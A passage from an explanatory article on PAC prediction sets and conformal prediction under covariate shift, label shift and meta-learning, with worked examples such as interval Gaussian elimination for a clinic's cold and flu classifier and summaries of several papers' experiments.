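Pournaderi's method can also use intervals for the weights, with the same worst-case choice as PS-W. In the driving example, the misses then account for 43 of a total weight of 851, again 5.1%. The method does not supply the weight intervals, which must come from data independent of the calibration set. It also needs several averages of the weights that rejection sampling does not require. When Pournaderi estimated these averages from 10,000 unlabelled source inputs in the rare-group design, the prediction intervals were 29% wider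 than the baseline, compared with 19% for rejection sampling.

If the developer has only one estimate of each weight, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + Δ, where Δ is the largest error that the wrong weights cause in the miss rate at any threshold. Weight errors unrelated to the scores don't weaken the guarantee. In one simulation with a correctly specified weight model, Δ was at most half a percentage point. But no method can determine Δ from the calibration data and the estimated weights alone.

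A second paper, from November, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026), studies how the error in coverage changes as the calibration set grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m exactly when the average squared weight over the source is finite, regardless of the largest weight. If the weights are unrelated to the misses, m weighted examples are worth m divided by the average squared weight. The 1,000 driving images would then be worth 640, compared with the 400 that rejection sampling keeps. For the rare group, 1,000 examples would be worth about 830, compared with the 48 that rejection sampling keeps.

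The November paper also covers weights fitted on the calibration inputs, as is common in practice. For suitable parametric models of the weights, coverage can then vary less than it would with the true weights. Resampling the data estimates this variation correctly only if the developer refits the weights on each resample. These results hold only in the limit of large samples.

A developer with a small labelled target sample can test the assumptions by comparing the weighted source scores with the scores of the labelled target examples, as Pournaderi proposes. A significant difference is evidence that the weights are wrong or that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. Finding no difference does not confirm either assumption, because the labels can change without changing the distribution of scores.

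## Prediction sets when label frequencies change, and for new tasks

Under label shift, there is only one importance weight per label, instead of one for every possible input, so a developer can compute exact intervals for the weights without assuming that the densities are smooth. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) bounds these weights by counting the classifier's predictions, then passes the intervals to the rejection-sampling algorithm from the covariate-shift paper.

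### From predictions to weights

Let C_ij be the probability, on source data, that the classifier predicts label i and the true label is j. These probabilities form the classifier's confusion matrix, which the developer estimates from the labelled calibration set. Let q_i be the probability that the classifier predicts label i on target data, which the developer can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

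Label j is w_j times as common in the target as in the source. Because the inputs typical of each label stay the same, the classifier mistakes label j for label i equally often in both. The share of target examples with true label j and prediction i is therefore C_ij × w_j, and adding these up over all true labels gives

q_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j, or q = Cw

Zachary Lipton and colleagues had used this equation in 2018 to estimate label shift.

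Suppose that half of a clinic's autumn patients have a cold and half have flu, and that a classifier recognises 90% of the colds and 80% of the flu cases. In winter, it predicts a cold for 34% of patients and flu for 66%. With colds as label 1 and flu as label 2, the equations are

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₂ = 0.34

0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₂ = 0.66

Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve such equations, subtracts one-ninth of the first equation from the second to eliminate w₁. That leaves 0.389 w₂ = 0.622, so w₂ = 1.6, and substituting this into the first equation gives w₁ = 0.4. Flu therefore accounts for 80% of the winter patients. The classifier's figure of 66% is too low because it labels a fifth of the flu cases as colds.

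### Gaussian elimination with intervals

The developer has only estimates of C and q, but each entry is the probability of an event the developer can count, such as the classifier labeling a flu patient as having a cold. Clopper-Pearson limits therefore give an exact interval for each entry. Si and colleagues then run Gaussian elimination on the intervals. In his University of Pennsylvania lecture, Bastani calls this abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that runs a program on ranges of values so that the result covers every possible output. Each arithmetic operation has an interval version. For example, subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c].

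Suppose that every entry in the clinic example is uncertain by 0.01 in either direction. (For the largest entry of C, that takes about 40,000 calibration examples at δ = 0.0005.)

1. The coefficient of w₂ after elimination is C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₂/C₁₁. It lies between 0.39 − 0.06 × 0.11/0.44 = 0.375 and 0.41 − 0.04 × 0.09/0.46 = 0.402.
2. The right-hand side is q₂ − C₂₁q₁/C₁₁. It lies between 0.65 − 0.06 × 0.35/0.44 = 0.602 and 0.67 − 0.04 × 0.33/0.46 = 0.641.
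3. Dividing the second interval by the first puts w₂ between 0.602/0.402 = 1.50 and 0.641/0.375 = 1.71.
4. Substituting this into the first equation puts w₁ between (0.33 − 0.11 × 1.71)/0.46 = 0.31 and (0.35 − 0.09 × 1.50)/0.44 = 0.49.

A less accurate classifier gives much wider intervals. If it predicted flu for 60% of flu patients and for 50% of patients with colds, the same uncertainty would put w₂ between 0.77 and 3.38. That interval includes 1, the weight when there is no shift, and extends well past 2, the largest possible weight when half of the source patients have flu.

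The method requires every target label to occur in the source, and C to be invertible, so that the equations have a single solution. The lower limits of the pivots, the diagonal entries that the elimination divides by, must also stay positive. The basic version requires the other lower limits to be at least zero, which is restrictive when there are three or more labels. If the classifier never confuses two of the labels in the calibration set, the lower limit for the corresponding entry starts at zero and can become negative after one elimination step. Si and colleagues give wider intervals that allow for negative limits.

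A developer can check the conditions on the limits, unlike the constant E in the covariate-shift paper. If the conditions fail, the algorithm stops without an answer. The method still assumes label shift, and the proof has the same small gap involving the weight bound b as the covariate-shift proof.

For K labels, K(K + 1) intervals must all hold at once, which is 110 for ten labels. Si and colleagues divide δ equally among these intervals and the final choice of threshold. With ten labels and δ = 0.0005, this division makes each interval about a third wider than if it were the only one. The elimination then widens the intervals further at every step.

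### Tests on five datasets

Si and colleagues created label shifts by resampling five datasets. The table shows the label whose share grew most in each of the larger shifts.

| Dataset | Labels | Calibration examples | ε | Share of that label, source → target | Its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC Heart (health survey) | 2 | 42,000 | 0.1 | 6% → 36.4% | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 27,000 | 0.1 | 10% → 40% | 4.0 |
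| AG News (articles) | 4 | 26,000 | 0.05 | 7.7% → 62.5% | 8.1 |
| Entity-13 (images) | 13 | 52,000 | 0.1 | 7.7% → 43.7% | 5.7 |
| ChestX-ray (X-rays) | 6 | 67,200 | 0.3 | 4.5% → 44.5% | 9.9 |

They chose δ = 0.0005 so that a valid method would have about a 95% chance of staying within ε in all 100 trials. Their method, which they also call PS-W, met the guarantee on every dataset. PS-C, which divides ε by the largest possible weight, also met it on every dataset, but its prediction sets were larger under these shifts.

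Uncorrected sets, weighted conformal prediction and PS-R did not reliably meet the guarantee, though weighted conformal prediction is not designed to. PS-R's failure on the heart data and Entity-13 is stronger evidence for using intervals, because PS-R differs from PS-W mainly in ignoring uncertainty in the weights.

PS-W did less well when the shift was small and data were limited. When the frequency of one CIFAR-10 label rose only from 10% to 18.2%, PS-W's sets were about as large as PS-C's. With such a small shift, uncertainty about the weights can matter more than the shift.

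A simpler method needs no weights or target data. Under label shift, the scores within each label keep the same distribution, so a developer can choose a separate threshold for each label from source examples. If the sets miss at most a fraction ε of every label, they miss at most ε of any mixture of labels, so the method protects against every possible label shift. On the heart data with a small shift, Si and colleagues found that this method approximately met the target error rate but produced larger sets than PS-W.

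### Tighter intervals from constraints

Interval elimination gives wider intervals than necessary because it can use both the lowest and highest values of the same entry in one calculation. In the clinic example, the lower limit of 1.50 for w₂ uses C₂₁ = 0.06 in the numerator and C₂₁ = 0.04 in the denominator, so no single confusion matrix gives that limit.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, avoid this by not solving the equations at all. They keep every set of non-negative weights that satisfies two inequalities for each predicted label i:

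Σ_j (upper limit of C_ij) w_j ≥ lower limit of q_i

Σ_j (lower limit of C_ij) w_j ≤ upper limit of q_i

They prove that these are exactly the weights that some C and q within the intervals could produce. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the smallest and largest value of each weight. The resulting intervals are never wider than those from Gaussian elimination. In the clinic example, they are 0.314 to 0.486 for w₁ and 1.514 to 1.686 for w₂, which are 5% and 19% narrower.

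The difference grows with the number of labels. On synthetic data with 200 or more labels, the elimination intervals were typically about 1,900 times as wide as those from linear programming. Linear programming took longer to run, but only 1.7 seconds for 500 labels.

Narrower intervals do less to shrink the prediction sets. On N24News, a dataset of news articles in 24 categories, Li and colleagues built conformal sets from both kinds of interval, and both kinds of set were much larger than those built with the true weights. Separate intervals allow every weight to take its worst value at once, even when the inequalities rule out that combination. Using only the allowed combinations brought the sets close to the size of those built with the true weights. But Li and colleagues approximated the worst case by sampling 1,000 of these combinations, so the guarantee no longer applies.

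Li and colleagues also tested a natural shift, with street images from Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Trailers made up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston. Conformal sets fell short of 90% coverage even with weights computed from the true label frequencies, which suggests that more than the label frequencies had changed. Sets based on weight intervals stayed above 90%, but they attribute this partly to the intervals' width, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the label shift assumption holds only approximately, collecting more data could therefore make the sets less reliable.

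### Guarantees for new tasks

In meta-learning, a developer trains a model on many related tasks so it can adapt to a new one from a few labelled examples. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car's image classifier that is calibrated on images from regions such as Texas and Massachusetts and then adapted to Alaska. The base algorithm would need at least 110 more labelled images from Alaska at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. Their algorithm, Meta-PS, instead reuses a threshold chosen on the earlier tasks.

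Its guarantee has three levels:

Pr[ Pr[ error ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here the error is the miss rate on future examples from the new task. The inner probability is over new tasks and the examples used to adapt to them, and the outer probability is over the calibration tasks and their data. With ε = α = 0.1, the sets miss at most 10% of labels on at least 90% of new tasks. This guarantee can fail if the calibration tasks were unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ.

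The algorithm applies the base algorithm twice.

1. For each calibration task, adapt the score function using a few of its labelled examples. Then run the base algorithm on the task's other labelled examples, with allowed miss rate ε and failure probability α/2, to get a threshold for that task.
2. Treat these thresholds as if they were scores, and run the base algorithm on them with allowed miss rate α/2 and failure probability δ. The result is a single threshold τ that is no higher than the thresholds of most tasks.
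3. For a new task, adapt the score function and use τ unchanged.

This works because τ can be compared with the threshold the new task would get from a full calibration set of its own. With probability at most α/2, that threshold would be too high to keep the miss rate within ε. With probability at most α/2, it would be lower than τ, by step 2. In all other cases, τ is at or below a valid threshold, so it is valid too. The developer never has to collect this calibration set.

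With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the base algorithm needs at least 225 tasks for the second step (the smallest N for which 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.00001). Park and colleagues used 500 tasks in their image and language experiments, where τ was the seventh-lowest threshold. They used 250 for the heart data, where τ had to be the lowest threshold, so a single unusual task could make the sets larger for every new task.

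Adam Fisch and colleagues proposed conformal prediction for meta-learning in 2021. According to Park and colleagues, even the PAC version of that method controls only the average miss rate across new tasks. An average of 10% could include a region where the sets miss half the labels. Meta-PS's three-level guarantee neither implies this one nor follows from it. It limits how many tasks exceed a 10% miss rate, but not by how much. If the sets missed every label on a tenth of the tasks and 10% of labels on the rest, the three-level guarantee would still hold, but the average miss rate would be 19%.

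Park and colleagues tested Meta-PS on mini-ImageNet (images), FewRel (relations between entities in sentences) and the heart data. In the first two, each task was to distinguish five classes, with five labelled examples of each for adaptation. Meta-PS kept the miss rate at or below 10% on at least 90% of new tasks in all three datasets. Fisch and colleagues' method did not, and neither did the base algorithm run on the pooled calibration data. On mini-ImageNet, the base algorithm failed even with 1.25 million pooled examples.

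The last baseline, PS-Test, ran the base algorithm on 20 labelled examples per class from the new task. In the five-class tests, PS-Test had 100 examples but needed 110, so it had to return all five labels every time. Park and colleagues call it "too conservative", but the comparison is weak evidence of how Meta-PS would perform against a baseline with slightly more data. On CIFAR10-C, a set of corrupted images, PS-Test had 200 examples and needed only 52 because ε was 0.2, and it did only slightly worse than Meta-PS.

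The guarantee assumes that the calibration tasks and the new task are independent draws from one distribution of tasks. The experiments only approximate this. The 500 mini-ImageNet calibration tasks all came from the same 16 classes and 9,600 images, while the test tasks came from 20 other classes. The heart data had 53 tasks a year, mostly US states, so the same states appeared in the calibration years and in the test year.

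Park and colleagues argue that the assumption is often reasonable, for example when users add new labels to a system in no particular order. The assumption is harder to defend for the car. If a company enters Alaska last because its roads are unusually difficult, Alaska is not a random draw from the regions where the company operates.

### When neither shift assumption holds

If both the label frequencies and the inputs typical of each label can change, unlabelled target data may not be enough to choose useful thresholds. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study sets that must reach the required coverage for each label. They compare two targets with identical inputs but different labels, as Afrin and Shihab do in their proof for calibration.

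Suppose some of a hospital's X-rays are blurred, and the network gives pneumonia a low score on blurred images. The pneumonia cases might all have clear images, or many might have blurred ones. A method without target labels cannot distinguish these possibilities, however many unlabelled images it has. To cover pneumonia if many cases have blurred images, it must often include pneumonia in the sets for blurred images, which makes those sets needlessly large if every case has a clear image.

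The result does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift, because those assumptions exclude many of the possible target distributions. Under pure label shift, for example, pneumonia patients would have blurred images as often as in the source data, so thresholds set separately for each label on that data would still work.

Han and colleagues also calculate how many target labels are needed. Their procedure runs a version of the base algorithm separately on the labelled target examples of each class. With ten classes, a 10% miss rate and an overall failure probability of 5%, it needs at least 57 examples of a class before it can leave that class out of a prediction set. Estimating the thresholds accurately takes more examples, and halving the error takes about four times as many. They prove that no method using a fixed number of labelled examples per class can improve on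 this rate in general.

With fewer labelled target examples, a developer can aim for a guarantee averaged over all classes. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split a small labelled target set into two parts and use the first to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's top prediction is correct. Its inputs can include the original model's confidence and an example's distance from the training data. When there are only two possible labels, an audit score of 0.7 assigns probability 0.7 to the original prediction and 0.3 to the other label.

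They then use the second part to calibrate prediction sets based on these new probabilities. Because this part comes from the target, the sets have marginal coverage under any shift between source and target, even if the audit model is poor. A good audit model makes the sets larger where the original model is likely to be wrong. However, labels used to train the audit model are not available for calibration.

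Zhou and colleagues do not aim for a PAC guarantee, but a developer could get one by running the base algorithm on the second part.
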